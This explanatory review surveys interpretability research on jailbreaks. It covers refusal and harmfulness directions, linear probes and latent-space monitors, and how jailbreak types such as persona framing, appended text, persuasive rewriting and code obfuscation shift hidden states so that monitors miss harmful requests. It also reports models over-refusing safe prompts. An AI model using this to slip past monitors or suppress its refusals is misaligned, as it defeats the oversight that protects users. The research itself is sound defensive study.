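# Jailbreaks, obfuscated activations and whether a model's internal boundary between safe and harmful requests tracks harm

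## Hidden states, learned boundaries and what they could be tracking

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to answer most requests but refuse some, such as requests for help killing someone or committing fraud. A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

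Between reading a prompt and writing a reply, the model computes many vectors of numbers, called hidden states or activations. A simple classifier can usually distinguish the hidden states of harmful requests from those of harmless ones. This is the basis for latent-space monitors, detectors that read hidden states rather than text and can therefore raise an alarm whatever the model goes on to write. These monitors fail too, and researchers use the term obfuscated activations for cases where the monitor classifies the hidden states as harmless but the model behaves harmfully.

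What these failures mean depends on whether the classifier was detecting harm, the model's decision to refuse, or just the way people phrase harmful requests. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, because outside researchers need a model's weights to read its hidden states. These models are small by current standards, so the findings may not carry over to the largest ones.

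### From a request to a hidden state

The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a few thousand numbers long in models of this size. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step as

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

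Here $h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. The attention term, Attn, brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term (a small network inside the layer) processes the information at that token's position. A 20-token request in a 32-layer model therefore has 640 hidden states, so anyone who wants to study a request's hidden state has to choose a token and a layer.

Attention in these models only runs backwards, so a token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), the hidden state at "kill" therefore contains nothing about Python. The whole request is first available at the last token of the instruction, which is one reason to read the hidden state there.

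The other usual position is a few tokens later, at the last token of the chat template before the reply. Chat models receive each request inside this template, a fixed wrapper with markers for the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. The model computes the first word of its answer from the hidden state at that last token. Both positions have access to the full request. To test whether the closing template tokens affect refusal, Zhao and colleagues deleted them and sent plainly harmful requests to three open models. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 Chat 7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 Instruct 7B and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 Instruct 8B. Refusal evidently depends partly on those tokens, though a prompt without them is also an unfamiliar input, and that alone could account for part of the drop.

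The position just before the reply is special only in models that answer straight away. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether the prompt alone determines if such a model refuses. The researchers took 1,946 prompts, had four open reasoning models write five chains of thought for each, and sampled five answers from every chain. Answers varied much less between refusing and complying when the researchers held the chain constant, so the outcome depended on the chain as well as the prompt. In one distilled 8-billion-parameter model (a small model trained on a larger one's outputs), the chain's opening sentence often decided the outcome, at least on the prompts where the chain mattered most.

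### Directions and probes

The simplest way to find a difference between two groups of hidden states is to subtract their averages. Take a set $D_+$ of harmful requests and a set $D_-$ of harmless ones, run each through the model, and record the hidden state $h(x)$ at one chosen layer and token. Then

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \mu_\pm = \frac{1}{|D_\pm|}\sum_{x \in D_\pm} h(x)$$

The vector $v$ is the difference-of-means direction. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compute theirs from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and rescale it to length one. To classify a new request, one measures how far its hidden state lies along $v$ and compares that with the midpoint between the two averages:

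$$v \cdot h - v \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ + \mu_-) > 0$$

With the unscaled $v$, this inequality holds exactly when $h$ is closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. The points where the left side equals zero form a boundary, which is a flat surface at right angles to $v$.

A linear probe has the same shape but gets its numbers by training. It computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

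and labels the request harmful if the score is positive. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probe makes as few mistakes as possible on labelled examples. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), the score goes through a sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, which converts it to a probability of harm, with a score of zero corresponding to 50%. After training on 3,600 examples, these probes sorted 76% of 400 further examples correctly at the weakest of the shallow layers and 93% at the best of the later ones.

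The two methods can give different directions from the same data. Subtracting averages ignores how widely each group scatters around its average, whereas a probe can use any feature that helps sort the examples. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) describes the trained probe's direction as often more precise. But if every harmful training example happened to be a command and every harmless one a question, a probe could sort them perfectly by grammar alone.

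In either case, the boundary is one that the researchers fitted. Separability is the degree to which some boundary sorts the two groups correctly. It shows that the hidden states contain information that correlates with the labels, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

### How to score a probe

Accuracy is the share of requests that the probe sorts correctly. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags as harmful. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers call AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

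*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses AUROC to measure separability, a natural choice because AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold. A working detector does need a threshold, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee reliable detection. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on base models (before any chat training) in four model families kept a similar AUROC on two later versions of each model. But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign ones that merely sounded harmful.

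When harmful requests are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. If 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful and a probe flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 999 false alarms and catches at most 100 harmful requests. A probe that flags everything catches every harmful request but is useless. For this reason, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many benign prompts as the model itself refused, then counts the harmful prompts it catches. The model's refusals require no monitor, so a monitor should catch more harmful prompts than the model already refuses.

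### The refusal direction

Much of the present debate starts from a result that Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. As Chua and colleagues describe the method, they took the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions at the last token before the reply. Then they intervened on the running model. To remove a direction $\hat r$ of length one, subtract from every hidden state whatever part of it lies along that direction:

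$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This held in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, and removing the direction did little damage to their general abilities. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. It supports a stronger conclusion than a probe's accuracy can, because a probe can pick up information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. If changing one direction switches refusal off and on, refusal depends on something along that direction.

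Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five perpendicular axes, in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet steering along these different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied four reasoning models and found that removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all of them, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on benign reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

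The name "refusal direction" is also slightly more specific than the original method justifies. The method used subtraction to compare harmful instructions with harmless ones. Chat models refuse nearly all of the former and answer nearly all of the latter, so the resulting vector could as easily be called a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues use that name for a separate direction, which they take from the last token of the instruction. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by contrasting prompts that their models consistently refused with prompts that they consistently answered.

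### What "harmful" means in these experiments

Nearly all of this work labels requests as harmful or harmless according to the dataset they come from. The harmful requests usually come from AdvBench, a public collection of blunt requests for help with crimes and other wrongdoing; JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench are similar. The harmless requests often come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that researchers compiled for training chat models, or the comparable UltraChat. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained and tested probes on pairs of such datasets. The probes were more than 98% accurate in almost every case, but their accuracy fell steeply on datasets they had not trained on.

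An AdvBench request differs from an Alpaca instruction in at least four ways: helping with it would do damage, a competent reader (or model) would recognise this, a chat model refuses it, and it uses words like "bomb" and "steal". A boundary that follows any one of these differences will separate the two datasets almost perfectly, so it could be tracking any of them.

The boundary could be tracking harm in the world, which is what a safety team would want. Of the possibilities, this is the hardest to judge from a prompt. The damage an answer does depends on who asks and what they do with it, so the harm labels on a list of prompts are somebody's estimates.

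The boundary could instead follow the model's own judgement of harm, meaning whatever internal assessment the model would use if asked whether the request could hurt anyone. If that judgement is wrong about a request, a boundary that follows it faithfully will be wrong about that request too.

The boundary could instead track the model's decision to refuse, which can have nothing to do with danger. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge and found that both involve a shared internal commitment to refuse, along with parts specific to each type. A monitor tuned to the shared part would also flag harmless questions the model can't answer, such as one about an obscure village. But refusal can't fully explain why harmful and harmless prompts are separable. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*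 reports that a probe can already tell them apart in base models, before the chat training that strengthens refusal.

The last candidate is wording: vocabulary, sentence pattern and tone that go with harmful requests without making them harmful.

### Three requests that pull the candidates apart

The standard lists cannot distinguish these possibilities, so researchers need requests for which the possibilities predict different results. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) provides such cases, with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by a small edit. For example, asking how to kill a Python process is safe even though it resembles asking how to kill a person.

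Models of that period often refused safe prompts. Llama 2 Chat 70B, with its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4%. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts in which a violent-sounding act took place in a setting such as a video game or a boxing ring. Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3 8B still refused a question about how to "strangle" financial options.

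The third case is the request about killing a person, disguised by persona framing, persuasive rewriting or code obfuscation so that the model answers it. The table shows where each request would fall under each account of the boundary.

| If the boundary tracks | Open request about killing a person | Request about killing a Python process | Disguised request about killing a person, which the model answers |
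|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the world | Harmful side | Harmless side | Harmful side |
| The model's judgement of harm | Harmful side | Harmless side, if the model understands the phrase | Depends on whether the disguise changes the judgement |
| The decision to refuse | Harmful side | Harmful side if the model refuses, otherwise harmless side | Harmless side |
| Wording | Harmful side | Harmful side | Depends on how much of the original wording survives |

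The first column shows why high accuracy on AdvBench reveals little about what the boundary tracks. The Python question clearly distinguishes a boundary that tracks wording from one that tracks harm. If the model refuses the question, it also helps distinguish tracking refusal from tracking harm.

Disguised requests are harder to interpret because different disguises change different things. Persona framing can keep the original request word for word, so if its hidden state stays on the harmful side of the boundary, either the harm or the wording could be the reason. Code obfuscation changes both the wording and the model's response. If the boundary misses such a request, it might be tracking the wording, the absence of a refusal, or the model's mistaken judgement that the request is harmless.

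## The view that jailbreaks make a harmful request look harmless to the model

The most natural explanation for a successful disguise is that it makes the model misjudge the request as harmless. On this view, the boundary accurately reflects the model's own judgement of harm, which several papers call its perception of harm, and training has taught the model to refuse whatever it judges harmful. An open request for help killing someone falls on the harmful side, so the model refuses. The same request wrapped in a story or a piece of code falls on the harmless side, so the model answers it, even though its refusal mechanism is working as intended.

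This view would explain why so many jailbreaks work even though they often look nothing alike, since they would all lower the model's internal judgement of how harmful a request is. Researchers can test it by checking whether successful jailbreaks produce hidden states closer to those of harmless requests than failed attempts do, whether different jailbreaks shift hidden states in similar directions, and whether reversing the shift restores refusal. If the view is right, a monitor that reads hidden states would miss the same harmful requests that the model mistakes for harmless ones.

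### Movement towards harmless requests

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, compared successful and failed jailbreaks on small chat models of that period. They first ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, similar in format and length, through each model and recorded the last token's hidden state at the final layer. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce each hidden state to two numbers. If $c_a$ is the average position of the harmless prompts and $c_r$ that of the harmful ones, the "acceptance direction" is

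$$e_a = \frac{c_a - c_r}{\lVert c_a - c_r \rVert}$$

This is a difference of means like the one in the previous section, except that it has two dimensions and points from harmful to harmless. In Llama 2 Chat 7B, those two dimensions accounted for about half of all the variation among the 200 prompts, and 86% of that half was variation between the two groups.

Lin and colleagues then applied three kinds of attack to 100 AdvBench requests: appended text, automatically varied persona prompts, and rewriting by another language model. In Llama 2 7B, the original requests were on average 85.0 units from the harmless centre, measured along the acceptance direction. With appended text, failed attempts averaged 72.6 and successful ones 45.5. With rewriting, the averages were 37.5 and 28.9. Successful prompts were closer to the harmless centre than failed ones for all three attacks in all three Llama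 models, as the view predicts.

But a prompt's position along this line can't be all that determines whether the model answers, because rewrites that failed (37.5) were closer to the harmless centre than appended-text prompts that succeeded (45.5). Some averages also rest on very few prompts. Only six of the 100 rewrites succeeded against Llama 2 7B, and only one persona prompt succeeded against Llama 3 8B.

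Outside the Llama models the pattern was weaker. In Gemma 7B, successful rewrites were slightly farther from the harmless centre than failed ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of explicit safety training, and the model did barely separate harmful from harmless prompts. Vicuna 7B is harder to explain this way, because it answered fewer than 4% of harmful requests without a jailbreak. Its original requests averaged 14.5 units from the harmless centre, while successful jailbreaks averaged between 17.2 and 31.7, depending on the attack, so the jailbreaks worked even though they moved requests away from the harmless prompts.

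Lin and colleagues also hypothesized that moving a harmful prompt along the acceptance direction makes a jailbreak more likely to succeed. To test this, they altered two families of attack to produce more of this movement and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given jailbreak. For appended text, the rate rose from 26% to 62% on Llama 2 13B. It also rose on three other models, and was already close to 100% on Vicuna 7B. For persona prompts, it rose from 2% to 9% on Llama 3 8B, hardly changed on three models and fell from 60% to 46% on Gemma 7B. Lin and colleagues attribute the persona results to the attack's volatile random search, which they say doesn't reliably produce the intended movement. That may well be right, but if so, the persona results are a weak test of the hypothesis.

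Paraphrasing the prompts also disrupted this movement. When another language model paraphrased the strengthened appended-text prompts before Llama 2 7B received them, successful jailbreaks fell from 75 in 100 to 5 in 100. The paraphrasing changed the hidden states much more in the two dimensions that separate harmful from harmless prompts than in the others. Jailbreaks made for Llama 2 7B also mostly failed on other models. Lin and colleagues conjecture that what counts as harmful inside a model is specific to that model and not closely related to a prompt's overall meaning.

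If paraphrasing a jailbreak moved it across the model's boundary between safe and harmful requests, the boundary would be a strange measure of harm, since two prompts with the same meaning should be about equally harmful. A more charitable reading is that paraphrasing probably removed the odd text that had been hiding the request. The view predicts that the request will look harmful again without that text.

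### A shift that many jailbreaks share

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) is the broadest test of the view, covering 26 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B were easy to jailbreak, whereas Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B resisted most of the attacks.

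For each effective jailbreak type $j$, Ball and colleagues paired every request $x$ with a jailbroken version $x_j$. They subtracted one hidden state from the other and averaged over a set $D$ of 282 pairs:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[h(x_j) - h(x)\right]$$

The result is a jailbreak vector, the average shift that this type of jailbreak produces at the last token of the instruction. Ball and colleagues took it from a middle layer, where earlier work had found steering most effective.

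Within each of the four easily jailbroken models, every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive cosine similarity, with means between 0.49 and 0.66. That is fairly high given how much the jailbreaks differ, from persona framing to near-nonsense strings. Because hidden states in these models tend to cluster anyway, Ball and colleagues added two control vectors. One came from translating the requests into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and the other from contrasting happy with sad statements. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to each other, although the gap was smaller in MPT 7B. Some of the similarity could still come from the extra text, since most jailbreaks make a prompt longer and add instructions, while translation does neither.

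Ball and colleagues' steering experiment is more informative. They selected 20 successful prompts of each jailbreak type, so the starting success rate was 100%. They then subtracted a jailbreak vector, usually one derived from a different type, from the hidden state at every token. This reduced the success rate to between 0% and 13% in Vicuna 13B, depending on the vector, and to zero with nearly all the vectors in Qwen 14B. Even the vector derived from near-nonsense strings stopped persona jailbreaks.

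Steering with a random vector of the same length also disrupted many jailbreaks, leaving success rates of 57% to 71% in the four models. Only the reduction beyond that can be attributed to the jailbreak vectors, and it is still large. The Llama models gave similar results on smaller samples (at most 50 prompts each), where 0% to 18% of jailbreaks still worked after steering with the jailbreak vectors and 57% to 85% still worked after steering with a random one. Conversely, adding the jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests made the four easily jailbroken models answer far more of them than adding a random vector did.

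So these jailbreaks share something that affects refusal. It is not necessarily a lower judgement of harm, because a jailbreak vector contains everything that the jailbreak changes. In Qwen 14B, which had the cleanest steering results, subtracting these vectors also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 16 percentage points.

To isolate harmfulness, Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT turn each harmful request into a harmless one while keeping its sentence structure and most of its words. For example, a question about building a bomb became one about building a house. They averaged the differences between the paired requests' hidden states to get a harmfulness vector. This controls for wording and sentence structure much better than comparing AdvBench with Alpaca.

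In Vicuna 13B, the hidden states for plain harmful requests rapidly became more similar to the harmfulness vector near the end of the instruction. The similarity there was lower for every type of jailbreak. The other models showed the same pattern, though the drop was much smaller in MPT 7B. The jailbreak vectors also pointed partly against the harmfulness vector in Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B and Qwen 14B, but not clearly in MPT 7B. Lin and colleagues, however, saw successful jailbreaks move away from harmless prompts in Vicuna 7B. The results may disagree because Lin and colleagues measured the final layer, while Ball and colleagues measured a middle one.

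The jailbreaks that lower perceived harm most don't succeed most often, though one might expect them to if jailbreaks work by lowering it. The largest drops came from two types that mix the harmful request with innocent writing tasks, and one of these succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B and 30% in Qwen 14B. A persona jailbreak with a smaller drop succeeded on 96% of requests in Qwen 14B.

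A defender of the view has two decent replies. First, refusal may depend on a threshold, so pushing a request far past it would achieve no more than pushing it just past. Second, Ball and colleagues measured the drop only in prompts that had succeeded. If a jailbreak works 30% of the time, their result doesn't show what happened in the other 70%.

However, the second reply leaves no failed prompts for comparison, so the measurements can't show that a drop in harmfulness distinguishes jailbreaks that work from ones that don't. The results for mixed prompts are also uncertain, because the hidden state at the end of the instruction may mostly reflect the innocent tasks.

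### Removing harmfulness from the jailbreak vectors

In their most important control, Ball and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak vector's effect comes from its harmfulness component. They removed the part of each jailbreak vector that lies along the harmfulness vector, using the same subtraction that removes a refusal direction from a hidden state. They repeated the steering experiment with the resulting residual vectors. If jailbreaks succeed by lowering harmfulness, subtracting a residual vector should no longer restore refusal, and more jailbreaks should succeed.

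The table gives the average percentage of previously successful jailbreaks that still succeeded after each kind of steering. It leaves out Llama 3 8B, for which the paper's summary figure conflicts with its detailed results.

| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.28 | 47.95 | 66.15 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.44 | 39.74 | 56.54 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.11 | 29.58 | 61.25 |
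| MPT 7B | 4.53 | 6.57 | 71.43 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.00 | 58.31 | 80.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.07 | 35.37 | 57.22 |

In Vicuna 13B, the full vectors stopped 64 percentage points more jailbreaks than a random vector did, while the residuals stopped only 18 points more. Removing the harmfulness direction, a single direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, therefore eliminated about 70% of the effect. In Qwen 14B, it eliminated about half. This is the best evidence for the view because it links the harmfulness direction to the model's behavior as well as to the arrangement of its hidden states.

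The harmfulness direction does not explain all of the jailbreak vectors' effect, because the residuals still stopped more attacks than a random vector in every model in the table. The residuals were also almost as similar to one another as the full jailbreak vectors, so the harmfulness direction makes up only a small part of what jailbreaks have in common. In most models, however, that small part accounts for much of the vectors' effect. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between jailbreaks. In Vicuna 13B, the residual from a jailbreak that imposes style rules still stopped about 90% of attacks, while the residual from one built on worked examples did no better than a random vector.

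MPT 7B is the clear exception. Removing the harmfulness direction raised the surviving share only from 4.53% to 6.57%, so nearly all of the vectors' effect came from other components. Jailbreaks may work differently in this model, or the harmfulness vector may have been a poor one. When Ball and colleagues added it to a harmless question about peaceful social change, MPT 7B opened with a disclaimer and then answered without refusing. They also note that, for all the models, a single direction may not capture everything a model represents about harm. Any harm information left in the residuals would make the other components look more important than they are.

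The deeper problem is how Ball and colleagues validated the harmfulness vector. They added it to harmless questions and checked that the models refused. Vicuna 13B, for example, would no longer say where to find online communities about gardening, and its answer referred to "illegal or unethical activities". That is a stock phrase in refusals, and a model pushed to refuse for any reason might produce it, so it's only weak evidence that the model now classified gardening as harmful.

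A direction that represented only refusal would pass the same test, and these pairs, like those used to find the original refusal direction, differ in refusal as well as in harm. The control therefore establishes that, in most of these models, jailbreaks reduce something that causes refusal when increased. This could be the judgement of harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two. Later work finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that some jailbreaks that succeed often with little suppression may leave the model's recognition of harm intact but stop it from triggering refusal.

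### From shifted hidden states to the parts that shift them

In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security, 2026), He, Wang and colleagues tried to find the parts of the network responsible for the shift. An earlier version appeared as *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They tested seven jailbreak strategies on Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B. As in Ball and colleagues' study, a language model supplied the harmless comparisons, here by rewriting 200 AdvBench requests. The researchers trained probes on 70% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy approached 99% from about the tenth layer onwards.

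In Llama 2 7B, the probes classified three kinds of jailbreak as safe in every layer: code obfuscation, nested fiction and requests recast as other tasks. They classified persona prompts and rewrites by another model as safe only in the early layers, and as harmful by the final layers. The early-layer results are weak evidence, since the probes were less accurate there even on ordinary prompts.

Some jailbreaks succeeded even though their hidden states stayed close to those of plainly harmful requests. These contradict the strongest form of the view, unless the model's judgement changes after it starts to reply. That seems to have happened in one of He and colleagues' examples, where Llama 2 7B began by refusing a persona prompt, the internal signs of refusal faded, and the model went on to answer. But when Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness and refusal separately, they found that under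 persona framing and rewriting, both signals came back strongly during the reply, too late to stop it.

To trace where the shift comes from, He and colleagues examined the MLPs and the attention heads, which are the parallel units that make up each layer's attention term. The vector that each component adds to the hidden state makes some next words more likely and others less so. For a component with output $F_c(x)$, they defined a refusal score

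$$rs_c = F_c(x)\cdot u_{-} - F_c(x)\cdot u_{+}$$

where $u_-$ and $u_+$ are the vectors the model uses to score a refusal word such as "Sorry" and an affirmative word such as "Sure". A high score means that the component pushes the reply towards refusal.

A few components had much larger scores than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, one attention head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one in layer 26 contributed most to affirmation. The same two heads stood out in Vicuna 7B, a further-trained version of Llama 2. Nested fiction reduced the refusal head's activity in Llama 2 7B to about 10% of its level on plain harmful requests, while the affirmation head became as active as it was on safe ones. Appended text left the refusal head fully active and increased only the affirmation head's activity.

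He and colleagues then tested whether the probability of "safe" that the probe assigned to jailbreak prompts correlated with the shift in these components' activity towards affirmation. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 in all five models. Jailbreaks therefore appear to make a harmful request look safe by changing the activity of a few components.

The two quantities are not independent, though. He and colleagues chose the words "Sure" and "Sorry" by finding the words whose scores the probe's direction raises or lowers most. They then selected the components that push hardest towards those words. A component's output becomes part of the hidden state, so one that pushes towards "Sure" will also tend to push the hidden state towards the probe's safe side. The method itself therefore produces some of the correlation, and the study doesn't measure how much.

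The decoded words are also what we would expect if the boundary followed the model's decision to refuse. In Llama 2 7B, two of the three kinds of probe gave words such as "Sure" and "certain" at the safe end and "cannot" at the harmful end. The words from the third, an ordinary linear probe, were mostly uninterpretable. He and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the probes had found safety-related concepts, but these are words for agreeing and declining, and none of them means dangerous or cruel.

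That doesn't prove the boundary is unrelated to harm. The decoding method identifies words the model might produce next, and at the end of a prompt those are naturally the openings of replies. The method would miss a judgement of harm that didn't favour any particular next word. He and colleagues also caution that accurate probes don't show that a model relies on the same boundary when it refuses.

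A newer result is ambiguous in a similar way. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examines steering for innocent purposes, such as making a model more compliant or having it answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both kinds of steering moved harmful requests towards the harmless ones, and compliance steering carried a substantial fraction of them across the boundary. The models also became easier to jailbreak. For a linear probe with weights $w$, adding a steering vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the score by

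$$\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

This change is the same for every prompt at the layer where the vector is added. Harmful and harmless requests move together, so a harmful request can cross the old boundary while remaining as easy to distinguish from harmless ones as before. The view predicts the link between crossing the boundary and jailbreak risk, but a vector for compliance or for JSON output has no obvious connection with whether a request would hurt anyone.

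## The view that the model still registers harm and only refusal fails

If a vector for compliance can push a harmful request across the boundary, a jailbreak might do the same without weakening the model's representation of the request as harmful. On this view, many of the boundaries that researchers label "harmful" separate requests the model refuses from requests it answers. A jailbreak weakens whatever leads to refusal, so the hidden state crosses the boundary and the model answers, but a separate signal of harm remains elsewhere in the model.

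Harm and refusal almost always coincide in the usual training data, so a probe may pick up a mixture of the two. But if a separate harm signal survives a jailbreak, a monitor that reads it could catch the request even when the model answers it.

### Crossing the boundary with the harm signal unchanged

Suppose that a hidden state had only two coordinates, one for harm and one for refusal, and that training produced a probe with weights $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and offset $b = -0.5$. A plain harmful request, which the model recognises and refuses, sits at $(1, 1)$. Its score is

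$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.9$$

so the probe labels it harmful. A jailbreak then lowers the refusal coordinate to $-0.2$ and leaves the harm coordinate at 1:

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.2) - 0.5 = -0.06$$

The request is now on the harmless side, although its harm coordinate hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the two scores would probably conclude that the jailbreak had made the model represent the request as harmless.

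The same probe also wrongly flags a harmless request that the model refuses. For example, the question about killing a Python process is at $(0, 1)$ and scores 0.3. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ and the same offset would give refusal no weight and classify all three requests correctly.

Real hidden states have thousands of unlabeled coordinates. Researchers who hold this view therefore have to show that separate axes for harm and refusal exist and that jailbreaks move requests mainly along the refusal axis.

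### Requests on which harm and refusal disagree

Zhao and colleagues looked for the two axes in Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. They divided requests into four groups: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones it accepted, harmful ones it accepted and harmless ones it refused. Harm and refusal go together in the first two groups, so only the last two can show which one a boundary follows. The hidden states of accepted harmful requests should resemble those of refused harmful requests if hidden states cluster by harm, and those of accepted harmless requests if they cluster by refusal.

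The accepted harmful requests came largely from Sorry-Bench, because the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest. For each layer $l$, Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the first two groups to get two centres, then gave every other request a cluster score:

$$s^l(h) = \cos\left(h, \mu^l_{\text{refused harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h, \mu^l_{\text{accepted harmless}}\right)$$

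A positive score means that the hidden state points more nearly towards the refused harmful requests than towards the accepted harmless ones.

At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the models accepted had positive scores on average, and harmless requests that they refused had negative ones. This held across the layers of all three models, so the hidden states at that token seemed to track harm. At the last template token, just before the reply, the pattern reversed, with accepted harmful requests resembling accepted harmless ones and refused harmless requests resembling refused harmful ones. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, and the last instruction token was the only one where both groups fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model.

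This view offers another explanation for some of the evidence in the previous section. Lin and colleagues measured hidden states at the last token, where successful jailbreaks may resemble harmless prompts because the model is about to answer both. That explanation doesn't account for the results from Ball and colleagues, who measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction and still found that jailbreaks lowered it. Their results could still fit the view, though, because a lower score can be on the harmful side.

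The threshold of zero is a convention that assigns each hidden state to the nearer cluster centre. Zhao and colleagues caution that the right threshold may lie elsewhere, because the clusters are probably fuzzy and overlap. Any claim that a particular request "still looks harmful" therefore depends partly on the choice of threshold. The reversal is more robust, because the two groups swap order between the two tokens whatever the threshold.

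Zhao and colleagues also computed a direction from each position. In Llama 2, the harm direction and the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. When added to harmless requests, the harm direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and the refusal direction up to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harm direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harm signal may contribute to refusal without always being enough to cause it, which is what this view requires.

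### Which jailbreaks leave the harm score high

To apply the method to jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues averaged the cluster score over all layers. They used the average at the last instruction token as a harm score and the average at the last template token as a refusal score. The jailbreaks they tested were appended near-nonsense text, persona templates and persuasive rewriting.

Appended text and persona templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harm score stayed high in some cases. Persuasive rewriting sometimes pushed the harm score below zero. The view that only refusal fails therefore fits some jailbreaks, while others fit the rival view that the model misjudges the request. Wording could also explain the difference, since only persuasive rewriting replaces much of the original request.

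Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a request if the score is positive. They computed its centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They then compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of prompts each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first. All the jailbreak prompts had succeeded against the model in question.

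| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended text | 100 vs 100 | 91.0 vs 99.2 | 100 vs 97.8 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 41.6 vs 0 | 65.0 vs 6.8 | 75.0 vs 17.8 |
| Persona templates | 100 vs 76.0 | 100 vs 50.0 | 53.5 vs 91.4 |
| Harmful requests accepted without a jailbreak | 93.9 vs 45.5 | 59.3 vs 37.3 | 54.6 vs 59.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 100 vs 84.4 | 78.5 vs 50.0 | 91.6 vs 50.0 |

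In Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75% of the persuasive prompts that the model had answered, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. However, the test included no harmless requests written in the same persuasive style, so it doesn't measure how often Latent Guard would flag a request for its style alone.

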